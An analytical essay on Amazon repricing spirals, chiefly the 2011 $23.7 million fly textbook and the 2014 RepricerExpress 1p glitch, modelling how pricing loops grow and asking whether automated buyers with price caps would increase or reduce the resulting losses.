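# Why early repricing spirals did little harm, and whether automated buyers change that

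## The $23.7 million textbook and the argument built on it

Many online sellers use a repricer, software that changes their prices automatically, usually in response to what rivals charge. Most of the changes are small. Victor Rosenman, the chief executive of the repricing firm Feedvisor, said in CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) that a book's price usually moves by pennies. Now and then, though, two or more repricers react to one another and push a price far above or far below any sensible value. This is called a repricing spiral. The best-known example raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93 on Amazon in April 2011, though nobody has reported a sale at that price.

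A common explanation for the lack of harm is that shoppers refused to buy at the inflated price and onlookers noticed it. That explanation matters more now that software also does some of the buying. An automated buyer is any software that can complete a purchase without a person approving it. It may be a fixed rule that reorders printer ink when stock runs low, or an AI agent, a system built on a large language model that plans and takes actions such as searching, negotiating and paying for a person or firm. If human refusal kept the 2011 spiral harmless, automated buyers could remove a safeguard. There is less to worry about if something else kept it harmless, or if software rejects bad prices more reliably than people do.

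### The episode

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, a blog post by UC Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen that Gizmodo republished, gives the fullest account. A postdoc in his lab had gone to Amazon to buy an extra copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, from $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping. Eisen suspected a prank at first. But both new copies came from established sellers, profnath with over 8,000 ratings in the previous year and bordeebook with over 125,000, and the prices looked too random for a person to have chosen them.

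When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had climbed to nearly $2.8 million. By that evening the more expensive copy was listed at $3,536,675.57. Eisen worked out each seller's pricing rule. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Neither multiplier looks odd by itself, but together they raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent each full round. According to CNN, Eisen followed the listing from 8 April until the price peaked on 18 April. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much.

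The profnath rule is easy to explain, since a seller with a copy on the shelf wants to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. It is harder to explain why bordeebook would charge 27 per cent more than a rival whose price shoppers could see. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book. On this account, it listed a copy that it could buy from profnath if an order came in, relied on its many good ratings to attract the order, and set the markup to cover the cost of getting the book. Neither the sellers nor Amazon answered CNN's questions, so this is unconfirmed. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, the rare-book dealer Dan Gregory (2011) described another motive, which could apply even if bordeebook owned the book. He wrote that some sellers deliberately price above everyone else in the hope that a buyer will assume their copy is better. Either motive would produce the same rule. Evidently,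 neither firm had set a maximum price. Rosenman told CNN that sellers can easily set one and that he was surprised these sellers had not.

The fall on 19 April corrected the price but left at least one of the pricing rules running. In *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, Anderson found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found a new copy at $976.98 on 25 April. By 26 April, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, profnath had dropped out and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

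### The argument

The worry about automated buyers takes the 2011 episode as a near miss. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. A listed price costs nobody anything until someone trades at it.
2. In 2011 human buyers saw the inflated price and declined.
3. Outsiders noticed the price while it was still only a listing, which left time for a correction.
4. Software that buys may do neither: it may accept the price, and it may alert nobody.

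If all four hold, a spiral that meets automated buyers could end in real losses where the 2011 spiral ended in a funny story.

The harm depends largely on the window for intervention, the time between the first abnormal price and the first trade at such a price that cannot be undone. A refund can sometimes undo a trade even after settlement, the point at which money and goods have changed hands. For *The Making of a Fly*, the window stayed open throughout, as far as anyone has reported. The two new copies carried seven- and eight-figure prices for at least ten days, and nobody is known to have lost money. According to the argument, human buyers kept the window open, and automated buyers could close it as soon as they place an order.

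### Testing the argument against the record

The claim that a mere listing costs nothing is mostly right, but an absurd listing can raise other sellers' prices before anybody buys, because the repricers that Gregory describes usually set prices only from the other copies on Amazon. The claim also fits upward spirals, which repel buyers, better than downward ones. Gregory reports that most book prices under these programs fall, often to a penny, and people do buy at that price (the seller then makes money from the shipping charge). Amazon's own checks seem to have reflected this difference. In January 2010, fifteen months before the fly book's price passed $23 million, Consumerist's *$3 Billion CD Followup* (2010) reported that Amazon had several procedures for catching prices that were too low and none for prices that were too high, a gap that it meant to work on.

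The evidence that human buyers declined is weaker than the retellings suggest. The only would-be buyer on record is Eisen's postdoc. We don't know how many other shoppers opened the page, and no sales data ever came out. Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly* says only that there is no reason to think anyone paid $23 million. Turning down a textbook at that price takes no judgement, and shoppers gave up nothing by doing so, because used copies on the same page started at $35.54. With that alternative, a shopper would probably have passed over the new copies at $500 too. So we can't tell from this episode how much of the protection came from buyers' good sense and how much from the cheap used copies. A price spiral in something scarce and urgently needed would be a far better test.

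The spiral may also have cost a buyer money before the price became absurd. If it began from an ordinary price, it passed through $150 and $300 before it reached the millions, and $300 for a new copy of an out-of-print classic does not look like a mistake. A library that insisted on a new copy might have paid it. No such sale is on record, but nobody would have had a reason to report one. The sellers whom Gregory describes, who overprice on purpose, must find a buyer now and then or they would stop. People do sometimes accept even a ridiculous price. Techdirt's *Guy Buys $3 Billion CD-ROM* describes a man who ordered a disc on Amazon for $2,875,934,133.57. Amazon cancelled the order and did not charge him, so the power to cancel prevented a loss that the human buyer had not.

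Onlookers noticed the spiral late, and there is no sign that they ended it. The price had already passed $1.7 million when the postdoc came across it. At 27 per cent a round, climbing there from about $100 takes about forty rounds of increases, which apparently drew no comment. Eisen then watched for ten days. He sent a screen capture to Lawrence, the book's author, and discussed the case with others, and together they began thinking of ways to exploit two sellers whose next prices they could predict to the fifth significant digit. His post mentions no warning to either seller or to Amazon. He published it on 22 April, three days after the price fell, and CNN's report followed on 25 April, so publicity came too late to explain the correction.

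It is unclear who made the correction. Eisen writes only that somebody noticed. Anderson credits profnath, which is plausible because profnath's price moved first, but he offers no other evidence. An employee's routine check, a shopper's complaint or a call from Amazon could each have prompted it. Publicity is somewhat more likely to have stopped the second climb, because profnath had gone from the listing by 26 April, the day after CNN's report. But profnath would also have disappeared from the listing if its copy had sold.

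A larger problem is selection. Eisen thought it impossible that he had found the only upward spiral of this kind, and he was probably right, but a spiral that nobody notices goes unreported. The belief that early spirals did little harm rests on cases that somebody found amusing enough to write up. Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) illustrates what such a sample may miss. The post concerned a book listed on Amazon at $33,634.25 and on another site at $17.76. Its author wondered about a runaway repricer and about money laundering, one commenter suspected an error in a seller's spreadsheet, and nobody settled the question. Another commenter looked the book up on a price-tracking site. It had cost about $11 until November 2020, when it jumped to $850, and in July 2021, seventeen months before the post, it had reached about $38,000. Whether anyone bought a copy during those earlier spikes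 is unknown.

The 2011 record cannot directly test the claim about software that buys, because no automated buyer appears in it, but Eisen's guess about bordeebook suggests how one could have been involved. If a customer had ordered bordeebook's copy at the peak, bordeebook would have had to buy profnath's copy, then priced at about $18.65 million, to fill the order. A person would surely have stopped at that point. A program that places such orders automatically, and checks only that the customer's payment covers the cost, would have gone ahead. Nothing suggests that bordeebook ran such a program, but the example shows that an automated buyer can be part of a seller's own operation as well as a shopper's assistant. In a seller's operation, an absurd purchase price can pass the program's check because the sale price is even higher.

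### Who has voiced the worry

A reader immediately commented under Anderson's article that the duelling algorithms recalled the trading programs that precipitate market crashes, "but without the dire consequences". That comment contains half of the argument, that the same mechanism operated without the damage. It is harder to find a published explanation of why the damage was absent and what might change that. Most published warnings are about feedback between automated systems in general.

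*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, lists Eisen's post in its bibliography. Chiodo warns of "algorithmic collisions", which the designers of each algorithm may be unable to detect or measure beforehand, and says developers have a duty to detect and dampen them. His warning applies whether buyers are human or automated, because two repricers can collide even when all their customers are human, as profnath and bordeebook did.

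*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, gives a more dramatic version. It opens with an invented disaster in July 2028: AI agents at cloud companies mistake a surge of customers for an attack and lock them out, the resulting power demand leads other agents to impose blackouts, and the agents of millions of small investors rush to trade on the market swings. The essay likens this to a flash crash, a sudden plunge in prices like the one that hit American share markets in 2010, spread across every networked system. But it dismisses the harm from a single bad purchase, reasoning that if your agent pays too much for eggs, you will trust it less next time. On that view, an automated buyer that paid millions for a textbook would embarrass its owner, and the danger begins only when very many agents act at once. This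 is a fair challenge to the argument from the textbook, which supports only a warning to individual buyers unless it adds a premise about scale.

The same essay calls *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, probably the most comprehensive survey of what can go wrong between agents. The report covers far more than prices. The essay's summary of it lists collusion, deception of the agents' human handlers, exploitation by people or other agents, arms races and misinformation, but not overpaying.

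The source closest to this argument is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026. It sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents involved, and proposes controls for each type. The loosest setting is the open internet, where an organisation's agents deal with unknown counterparties and no central authority governs them. Reid and colleagues observe that some systems rely on the assumption that a human is on the other side of an interaction, and they cover the erosion of that assumption. An online shop with no price ceiling is a good example of such a system. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that agent failures are distinctive because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

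The textbook is excellent evidence that simple programs can drive each other to absurd results and that their owners may not notice for weeks, with both multipliers on record to at least four decimal places. It is much weaker evidence that human buyers were what prevented harm, because the only support for that claim is one postdoc's experience and a page full of cheap used copies.

### The case for automated buyers

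The opposing view is that people are more likely than software to pay an absurd price. A person shopping for a book looks at the first few offers, perhaps in a hurry, and may click on one out of curiosity or by mistake. Software can read all seventeen listings, check other shops, and pick the copy at $35.54. It can also apply a price cap, the highest price the buyer is willing or permitted to pay. With a cap of $60, a program rejects any copy above that price, whether it is listed at $61 or $23 million, however many purchases it attempts. Human buyers have been less reliable. Besides the man with the CD-ROM, there is the Georgia shopper in Gray (2018), *Woman Charged Over $7,000 for Toilet Paper Ordered on Amazon*, who waited more than two months for her refund.

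Defenders of this view can add that although Rosenman's remedy was for sellers to cap their own prices, a buyer with a cap is safe even if no seller has one. A program that rejects a price a thousand times higher than the others could also report it to its owner or the marketplace within seconds. In 2011, spotting the error depended on a biologist who reloaded a web page for ten days and then didn't tell anyone who could fix it.

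This is a strong case, and it means the fourth step of the argument, that software may accept the price and alert nobody, depends on how the software is designed. But it relies on the cap being a fixed sum, because a cap tied to market prices rises with the spiral. Market-linked caps are tempting to anyone who buys thousands of different items and cannot set a figure for each. A rule that permits any price within five per cent of the cheapest new copy would have approved profnath's copy at $18.65 million on 18 April 2011. Comparing offers also helps only if some of them lie outside the spiral. A program set to buy *The Making of a Fly* in any condition would have found fifteen such offers, but one set to buy only new copies would have had just two offers to compare, both produced by the same loop.

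## How a pricing loop grows, and what different buyers do to it

How well a price cap protects a buyer depends on how fast the price climbs and what the buyer compares it with. Eisen recorded the two sellers' multipliers, so we can work out both for the textbook. We calculated the unsourced figures below from the recorded prices and some stated assumptions, and they are not published findings.

### The loop

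Call profnath's multiplier *a* (0.9983) and bordeebook's multiplier *b* (1.270589). If profnath's copy starts at a price p₀, bordeebook sets its own price at b × p₀. At its next update profnath charges *a* times that, or ab × p₀. One full round has multiplied profnath's price by ab, and every later round does the same, so after *n* rounds the price is

p₀(ab)ⁿ

The price rises if ab is above 1 and falls if ab is below 1. Either way, it keeps moving until it hits a bound or somebody changes a rule.

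For the textbook, ab is 1.2684, so the price rose by 26.8 per cent a round, doubling about every 2.9 rounds and growing tenfold in just under ten. The formula closely matches the recorded prices. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price on the day the lab first looked as $2,198,177.95. Applying the formula to that price for ten rounds gives a figure within $50 of the peak, which came ten days later.

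All the growth came from bordeebook. Each time profnath updated its price, it undercut bordeebook by 0.17 per cent. To stop the climb, it would have had to undercut by more than 21 per cent, which a seller who only wants to be slightly cheaper than everyone else would never do.

Large markups are not unusual. Chen, Mislove and Wilson, in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, tracked best-selling products in 2014 and 2015 and identified 543 sellers who were very likely using repricers. Some of those who followed Amazon's own price stayed 15 to 30 per cent above it, possibly to cover Amazon's commission. But 70 per cent of those who followed the lowest price stayed within a dollar of it, and two such sellers can't push each other's prices up very fast. A steep spiral needs a seller with a large percentage markup and a rival who sets a price based on that seller's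 price.

The markup also has to be a percentage. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024), a survey of 185 repricers, gives an example of a rule that adds a fixed €5 to the cheapest rival's price. Against a rival that undercuts by one cent, that rule would raise the price by €4.99 a round, or about €254 after 51 rounds.

### How long the climb takes

Nobody recorded the price at which the spiral began. If it was $106.23, the price to which profnath later returned, the climb took about 51 rounds, 41 of them before Eisen's lab looked. A different starting price changes the count little. AskWoody's *The Making of a Fly* gives the book's original price as $32.95, which would add only five rounds. Starting at $1,000 would remove about nine.

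The assumption of one round a day is less certain. Eisen saw that pace during the last ten days, and if it held throughout, the climb began in late February 2011. But the second climb, after the reset, was faster. The price roughly quadrupled in the two days between Anderson's reading and CNN's, whereas two rounds of the old loop would have raised it by 61 per cent. On 26 April, AskWoody saw only bordeebook's new copy and inferred that its price must be following something else. If anything similar happened early in the first climb, the 41 rounds took less than 41 days.

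The formula doesn't set the length of a round. At one round a minute, the 51 rounds take 51 minutes. According to Chen and colleagues, Amazon's documentation in the mid-2010s allowed sellers to update a price only every 20 minutes, and at that rate the climb would take 17 hours. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) repeats a press report that by 2018 the average Amazon price changed every ten minutes, but it does not specify how many of those changes were reactions to a rival. In Calzolari and Hanspach's data, collected in October 2021, the median speed among the 50 repricers whose vendors stated one was 30 changes an hour. Two sellers taking turns at that speed would finish in an hour and 42 minutes. Of the 50 vendors, 21 advertised "instant" repricing, though some vendors said that Amazon limited outside tools to 30 changes an hour.

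These speeds are vendors' claims, and the real ones may be lower. Even so, someone who checked the page once a day could see the price rise from $106 to eight figures between one visit and the next. People had at least ten days to intervene on the fly book partly because its loop was slow, regardless of what buyers did.

### Where a loop stops

A repricer with a maximum price still needs an instruction for what to do when it reaches that price. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) modelled its experiment on commercial repricing dashboards and gave participants three options: go to the maximum, go to the minimum, or stay at the current price.

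The choice of setting affects whether the price stays too high. Suppose bordeebook had set a maximum of $200 and a minimum of $50, and that the climb began with its copy at $134.97. The first round takes it to $171.20, and the second would take it to $217.15, which is over the maximum. Under "go to the maximum", bordeebook charges $200, profnath follows at $199.66, and both prices stay there. Under "stay at the current price", bordeebook remains at $171.20. Under "go to the minimum", it drops to $50 and climbs again, repeating the cycle every six rounds. None of these prices is absurd enough for onlookers to find funny, but the first two settings leave a new copy permanently overpriced.

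Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, show that two sellers' prices must eventually either settle or cycle when each seller's rule depends only on the rival's price and both choose from a finite list of prices. With finitely many pairs of prices, some pair must recur, and from then on the sequence repeats. Their list runs only from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so their model could never produce the fly book's $23 million price. The book's sellers had no such list. Amazon had already accepted a listing of nearly $2.9 billion for a CD-ROM, and another 21 rounds of repricing would have taken the book past that.

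A pricing rule can also keep a loop from growing indefinitely. In one case that Chen and colleagues plotted, Amazon appeared to charge slightly more than the cheapest rival at prices below about $9 and to match the cheapest rival above that. If a rival always undercut Amazon by less than Amazon's premium, ab would be greater than 1 below $9 and less than 1 above it, so the price would hover near $9.

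### Adding a buyer

A buyer's loss from a spiral is

the sum, over all trades that stand, of (price paid − value to the buyer)

A cancelled or refunded trade does not count toward the sum. The seller gains most of what the buyer loses, so the harm is mainly a transfer.

The example buyer wants a new copy, values it at $106.23, and considers profnath's offer because it is cheaper. The table shows what four buying rules would do during the climb, assuming one round a day and a steady price for the 30 days before the climb. A market order is an instruction to buy at the best price available, whatever it is.

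| Buyer's rule | First refusal | Highest price accepted | Loss on that copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market order | Never | $18.65 million | $18.65 million |
| Fixed cap of $150 | Round 2 | $134.75 | $28.52 |
| At most 30% above yesterday's price | Never | $18.65 million | $18.65 million |
| At most 30% above the 30-day average | Round 2 | $134.75 | $28.52 |

The market order has no bound on its loss. The table stops at $18.65 million only because the spiral did.

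When the loop runs one round a day, the third rule protects the buyer no better than a market order. Each day's price is 26.8 per cent above the previous day's, which is within the tolerance, and it becomes the reference for the following day. The rule works only if more than one round separates the two prices it compares, because two rounds raise the price by 61 per cent. Eisen's first two readings happened to be that far apart, so a buyer with this rule would have refused the book at the second. The buyer would also refuse in a faster loop, since after two one-minute rounds yesterday's price is still $106. But if the price then stopped at some seller's maximum, the same buyer would accept it 24 hours later, because it would by then be the reference.

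A limit set 30 per cent above the 30-day average is harder to get past, because the average moves slowly. On the second day of the climb the average is still about $107, the limit is about $139, and the price is $171. The buyer keeps refusing as long as the price rises at that rate. The rule fails if the price levels off, because the average catches up and after about 20 days the buyer accepts the new price. It also fails if the price climbs slowly, since a price that rises by less than about 1.8 per cent a day never gets 30 per cent above its own 30-day average. At 1.7 per cent a day the price would still increase about 470-fold in a year, and the buyer would approve every purchase.

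A buyer who compared the two new copies with each other, again with a 30 per cent tolerance, would have bought either one on any day, because their prices were never more than about 27 per cent apart. Comparing them with the used copies would have exposed the error. When Eisen's lab first looked, the cheaper new copy cost about 48,700 times as much as the cheapest used one, at $35.54. This comparison needs a wider tolerance, though. At $106.23 the new copy already cost three times as much as the used one, so a 30 per cent limit would have ruled it out before any spiral began. With a limit of ten times the used price, the buyer could have paid up to $349 and would have refused from the sixth round.

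### What a cap leaves exposed

A fixed cap rules out absurd prices, so the main risk becomes a price just below the cap. With a cap of $150 and a value of $106.23, a buyer can lose at most $43.77 per copy. That is small for one book, but a firm that buys 10,000 items on the same terms could lose over $400,000 without the cap blocking a single purchase.

Slow spirals therefore cost a capped buyer more than fast ones. Suppose the buyer buys one copy every round. The textbook's loop passes through the range between $106.23 and $150 so quickly that the buyer makes one overpriced purchase and loses $28.52. If the price instead rises by 1 per cent a round, the buyer makes 34 overpriced purchases before the price reaches the cap and loses about $708 in total. If the price settles at $149 because that is a seller's maximum, the buyer loses $42.77 every round indefinitely.

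The loss formula also makes cautious buyers look better than they are, because it counts only trades that happen. A buyer who never buys anything has a loss of zero. If a real shortage raises the book's value to $200, the buyer with a $150 cap goes without it. The buyer with the 30-day average also goes without it at first, but eventually adjusts if the new price lasts.

The loss also depends on how many copies are for sale. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy, and if it had only one, the first market order would have taken it and ended the loop. The loss would then depend on when that order arrived. If there is a one-in-four chance each day of such an order, the copy will more likely than not sell by the third round, for $217 or less. If the chance is one in fifty, a sale doesn't become more likely than not until round 35, when the price is about $437,000. So with a single copy on sale,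 frequent careless buying ends the spiral at a small loss, and the huge losses happen when careless buyers are rare. But if the seller has many copies, the loop can continue after each sale.

### Downward spirals

When ab is below 1, prices fall and the seller is at risk. A falling price attracts buyers, and a buyer's cap doesn't slow the fall because every price on the way down is under the cap. Retail Dive describes automated price matching between Amazon and Walmart as an unsustainable race to the bottom.

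The size of the loss also differs. A price can rise without limit, so a single purchase at the top can ruin a buyer. Because the price can't fall below zero, a seller can lose no more on each copy than it is worth, and loses heavily only by selling many copies. One sale of the fly book at its peak would have cost the buyer as much as a seller would lose by selling about 175,000 copies for a penny each. Few sellers hold that many copies of anything, but automated buyers that search for bargains would buy up mispriced stock sooner than human shoppers would.

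A seller's obvious defence against a downward spiral is a minimum price. Some repricers undercut rivals until they reach the minimum and then jump back to a high price, which one vendor in Calzolari and Hanspach's survey calls an "oscillation" strategy. In one version of their experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues instructed an AI adviser to encourage a similar strategy of resetting to the maximum whenever the price would otherwise fall too low. This protects the seller, but the downward spiral then ends in a sudden price jump. A buyer without a cap who arrives just afterwards pays the seller's maximum, however high it is.

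### When the repricer learns from sales

Refusing to buy the fly book apparently didn't slow its price increase, since neither seller's rule seemed to adjust to a lack of customers. But a repricer that takes account of sales might lower the price if nobody bought at $500.

Many repricers claim to learn in a similar way. Calzolari and Hanspach report in their text that 74 of 185 claim to learn demand, but their summary table gives 111. Vendors that explain how they train their software use either the seller's past sales or experiments with different prices. Buyers' refusals then help the software correct its price, but completed sales can reinforce a wrong one.

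Airlines are a well-studied example in the other direction. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analyse an airline that uses past sales of expensive tickets to decide how many seats to hold back for them. It overlooks that some customers who would have paid the high fare bought a cheap ticket because one was available. Sales of expensive tickets fall, which seems to justify holding back fewer seats. The airline then sells more cheap tickets, which reduces sales of expensive ones further.

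Automated buyers could cause the opposite error. Suppose that 99 of every 100 buyers refuse to pay more than $150 and the other places a market order, accepting any price. At $150, the seller earns $15,000 from all 100 buyers. At any price above $15,000, it earns more from the one market order. A repricer that learns from revenue would tend to keep such a high price, and each sale would reinforce it.

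Learning can also raise prices without anyone buying at an absurd price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses sellers who try a range of prices, estimate demand with a model that is wrong, and then charge the price that would be best if the model were right. Under certain conditions their prices settle above the competitive level, and where they settle depends on the average prices they tried. The result is a modest, stable overcharge, which a buyer with an ordinary price cap would probably pay.

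The one-in-a-hundred share of careless buyers, the $150 cap and the 30 per cent tolerance are all invented figures, and the losses change a great deal with each of them. We can only learn how often real buyers, human or automated, follow any of these rules from experiments and records of actual purchases.

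## Retail pricing errors that human buyers acted on

Shoppers lost nothing by refusing to buy *The Making of a Fly* at $23 million. In December 2014, another pricing failure on Amazon produced absurdly low prices, and people bought in volume. The news reports mention no automated buyers, so the case is a fair test of whether people hesitate when a price is obviously wrong.

### The evening of 12 December 2014

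RepricerExpress was a repricer from a small company in Derry, Northern Ireland. Between about 7pm and 8pm that Friday, it cut sellers' prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p. Toys, clothes, mattresses, headphones and phones appeared at that price.

The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices* quotes several sellers. Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games as MB Housewares, had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour, with people buying 10, 50 or 100 copies of the same thing. One customer bought 95 board games at 99p each instead of £12.99. Another, in Kent, ordered 59 mobile phones at 1p each from Stephen Palmer's shop, TV Village. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* quotes a shopper who bought an incense holder and admitted not needing it. Few people need 95 copies of a board game, so some buyers presumably meant to resell.

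The wrong prices lasted longer than the hour reported in headlines. RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, wrote in a statement published by the trade news site Tamebay (2014) that new prices going to Amazon were correct within about an hour of the first reports. Replacing the wrong prices already on the site took a few more hours. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) includes the company's emails to its clients, which show that it was still looking for the cause at 21:33 and was restoring the original prices at 23:08. Early on Saturday, it said that work was largely complete. Silicon UK's *Amazon Glitch Leaves Thousands Of Items On Sale For Just 1p* reported that some items were apparently still priced at a penny after the weekend.

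### What Amazon cancelled and what it shipped

Amazon told Channel 4 News that it had immediately cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders and that only a small number had gone through. It gave no figures for either.

A seller's loss depended heavily on who packed the goods. Sellers who packed their own orders could cancel them on Saturday morning. Others used Fulfilment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stored their stock and shipped it without anyone checking the price. The video games retailer Go2Games used both methods. Its director, Craig Constantinides, estimated in City A.M.'s *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* that the failure had affected £358,000 of stock. The firm suspended the orders from its own warehouse, but Amazon shipped goods worth about 3 per cent of that total.

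| Seller | Orders or stock involved | Loss the seller reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MB Housewares | 1,600 orders for stock worth £50,000 to £100,000 | Over £30,000 already dispatched | The Guardian |
| Go2Games | Stock worth £358,000 | Goods worth £10,990.78 shipped for £146.59 | City A.M., Channel 4 News |
| Kiddymania (fancy dress) | 675 items, some normally £100 each | £15,000 to £20,000, by the owner's guess | The Guardian |
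| TV Village | 59 phones in one order | £1,500 | The Guardian |
| Pens and Leather (based in the US) | Not stated | Potentially about $80,000 | City A.M. |

Some of these orders could still have been stopped up to three days after the failure, but the people who had noticed it could not stop the warehouses from shipping them. Palmer phoned Amazon about the 59 phones, and 24 hours later Amazon's distribution centre marked them as dispatched. Lora Von Bury, a seller quoted in Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014), called within an hour. When she called again 50 hours later, an employee stopped two of her 30 remaining orders. According to The Guardian's *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*, sellers said penny orders were still leaving the warehouses on Monday afternoon, almost 72 hours after the failure.

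Cancelling an order could also damage a seller's rating, which a measure of harm that counts cancelled trades as zero leaves out. Amazon scored its sellers partly on cancellations and customer feedback, and Stuart Cameron, who sold cosmetics, told City A.M. that his account had gone from excellent to poor within hours. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* describes a boutique that received three one-star reviews from customers whose orders it had cancelled. Amazon promised not to penalise sellers, but they had to report the unfair reviews one by one.

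Amazon referred sellers to RepricerExpress about the goods that had shipped. When EcommerceBytes asked Doherty whether sellers would bear the whole loss, he said the company had no immediate answers. In *As vendors count the cost of the Amazon 1p glitch* (Palmer and Bowyer), Charlotte Bowyer of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that sellers had accepted this risk because RepricerExpress's terms of service made them liable for losses.

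### An unexplained cause

RepricerExpress does not seem to have ever publicly explained what went wrong. In a statement, Doherty mentioned only a problem that "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon" and promised an investigation.

Fortune nevertheless described a self-reinforcing loop in which the software repriced goods down to a penny, without citing a source. The operations researcher Dana Popescu, also without citing a source, gives a similar account of an unsupervised rule to price slightly below competitors in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce*.

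There are two reasons to doubt that sellers' repricers undercut each other in a loop. First, RepricerExpress was supposed never to go below the minimum price a seller had set, so undercutting alone would have stopped there. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* notes that the software somehow ignored this safeguard. Second, a loop may have been too slow. If Amazon's limit of one price change every 20 minutes applied, two sellers taking turns could have made about six cuts in an hour. Bringing a £100 costume down to a penny in that time would have required cuts of 78 per cent each, while undercutting by a penny at a time would have taken 9,999 cuts. A loop could have started earlier in the day or involved more sellers, but none of the sellers quoted describes seeing prices fall gradually. A fault that sent very low prices directly to Amazon fits the reports better,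 though this is only our inference.

In one real loop, a working minimum stopped the price from falling further. In April 2018 another repricing company, Informed Repricer (2018), explained a failure in its own software. A small code change had left a seller's identity blank, so the program could no longer detect when its client already held the Buy Box, the default offer on an Amazon page. It kept lowering the client's price to win the Buy Box until it reached the client's minimum.

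So the 2014 failure may not have been a repricing spiral. It is still good evidence about buyers, because they saw the price but not what caused it.

The scale of the RepricerExpress failure is also uncertain. The often-repeated figure of up to 75 million items comes from Feedvisor, a competitor. Business Insider attributed the figure to Feedvisor without reporting how the company had counted, and also gave a figure of around 2,000 sellers. That would mean an average of up to 37,500 items each, which is a lot for firms that, according to the Guardian, often operated from a garage or a spare bedroom. A day earlier, in *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas*, a post on Feedvisor's blog, Ben-David (2014) wrote that the failure hit "hundreds" of sellers. The post also advertised Feedvisor's safeguards.

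### Public notice as an advertisement

The argument from the fly book depends on buyers refusing a mistaken price and on onlookers' attention limiting the harm. In December 2014, buyers accepted the mistaken prices, and attention increased the harm. According to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*, shoppers spread the news on Twitter, and Go2Games found that people had posted links to its "deals" across the web.

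The order of events is clearer in a smaller Australian case. In October 2017 the retailer Appliances Online listed a KitchenAid mixer bundle at $281 instead of $799. Powell (2017) reports in *What Appliances Online's John Winning did when he realised a pricing error* that only a few customers bought it at first. Then somebody posted the offer on a bargain-hunting website, and 190 people had bought the bundle before the firm corrected the price. The firm honoured every sale, at a cost of nearly $100,000. Winning, the founder, thought customers had probably taken the price for an extraordinary deal, and said he might have decided differently if it had been a dollar.

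In 2014, the website of the British hardware chain Screwfix priced everything at £34.99, according to thinkTRIBE's *What can be learnt from Amazon's website price glitch*. This made a box of screws far too expensive and a sit-on lawnmower far too cheap. The orders thinkTRIBE mentions were for high-value goods such as the mowers. Screwfix controlled its own warehouse and could stop most of these goods from leaving.

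In 2014, Le Corre learned of his penny prices when a competitor phoned him. Palmer and Kiddymania's owner, Judith Blackford, noticed theirs when they received a sudden run of order notifications. Go2Games missed the warning for a while because its staff were at their Christmas party. Orders are a useful warning that the fly book's sellers apparently never had, but they arrive only after the seller has made some of the bad sales.

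Automated buyers might not have done more damage that evening. A price cap would not have stopped them, but a program that reorders one board game when the shelf is empty would have bought one copy, not 95. Software that searches for mispriced goods to resell would be a bigger threat, and some sellers believe they have already encountered it. In *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, an undated post on Amazon's forum for sellers, Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C describes listing a £599 product at £10 for one minute to compare Amazon's fees. The seller blames bots for the orders that arrived, though nobody has confirmed that the buyers were software.

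Go2Games recovered a little of its stock after it wrote to customers to explain what had happened and some returned their purchases. Constantinides said that a few felt "a bit like vultures", while others demanded delivery. His colleague Jess Wright thought most of the customers believed they were buying from Amazon and that nobody would get hurt. Buyers showed restraint mainly after they had ordered, when they learned who would bear the loss.

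### Onlookers who misread a price

Onlookers may also notice a strange price and misunderstand it. In July 2020, shoppers found cabinets on the furniture site Wayfair priced at up to $14,500. An anonymous Reddit user speculated, without evidence, that the listings were a front for child trafficking, partly because some of the cabinets shared names with missing children. Wayfair denied this and said the cabinets were industrial-grade and correctly priced, but that their descriptions didn't adequately explain the high price (Morris, 2020, *What causes crazy-high prices on Wayfair and Amazon?*). It temporarily removed the listings to rename them and improve the descriptions.

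If Wayfair was right, there was no pricing error. Public attention to the prices led to a false accusation and a better product description. It would also have been a poor way to find a real error, because the people looking at the prices were discussing an alleged crime, not repricing software.

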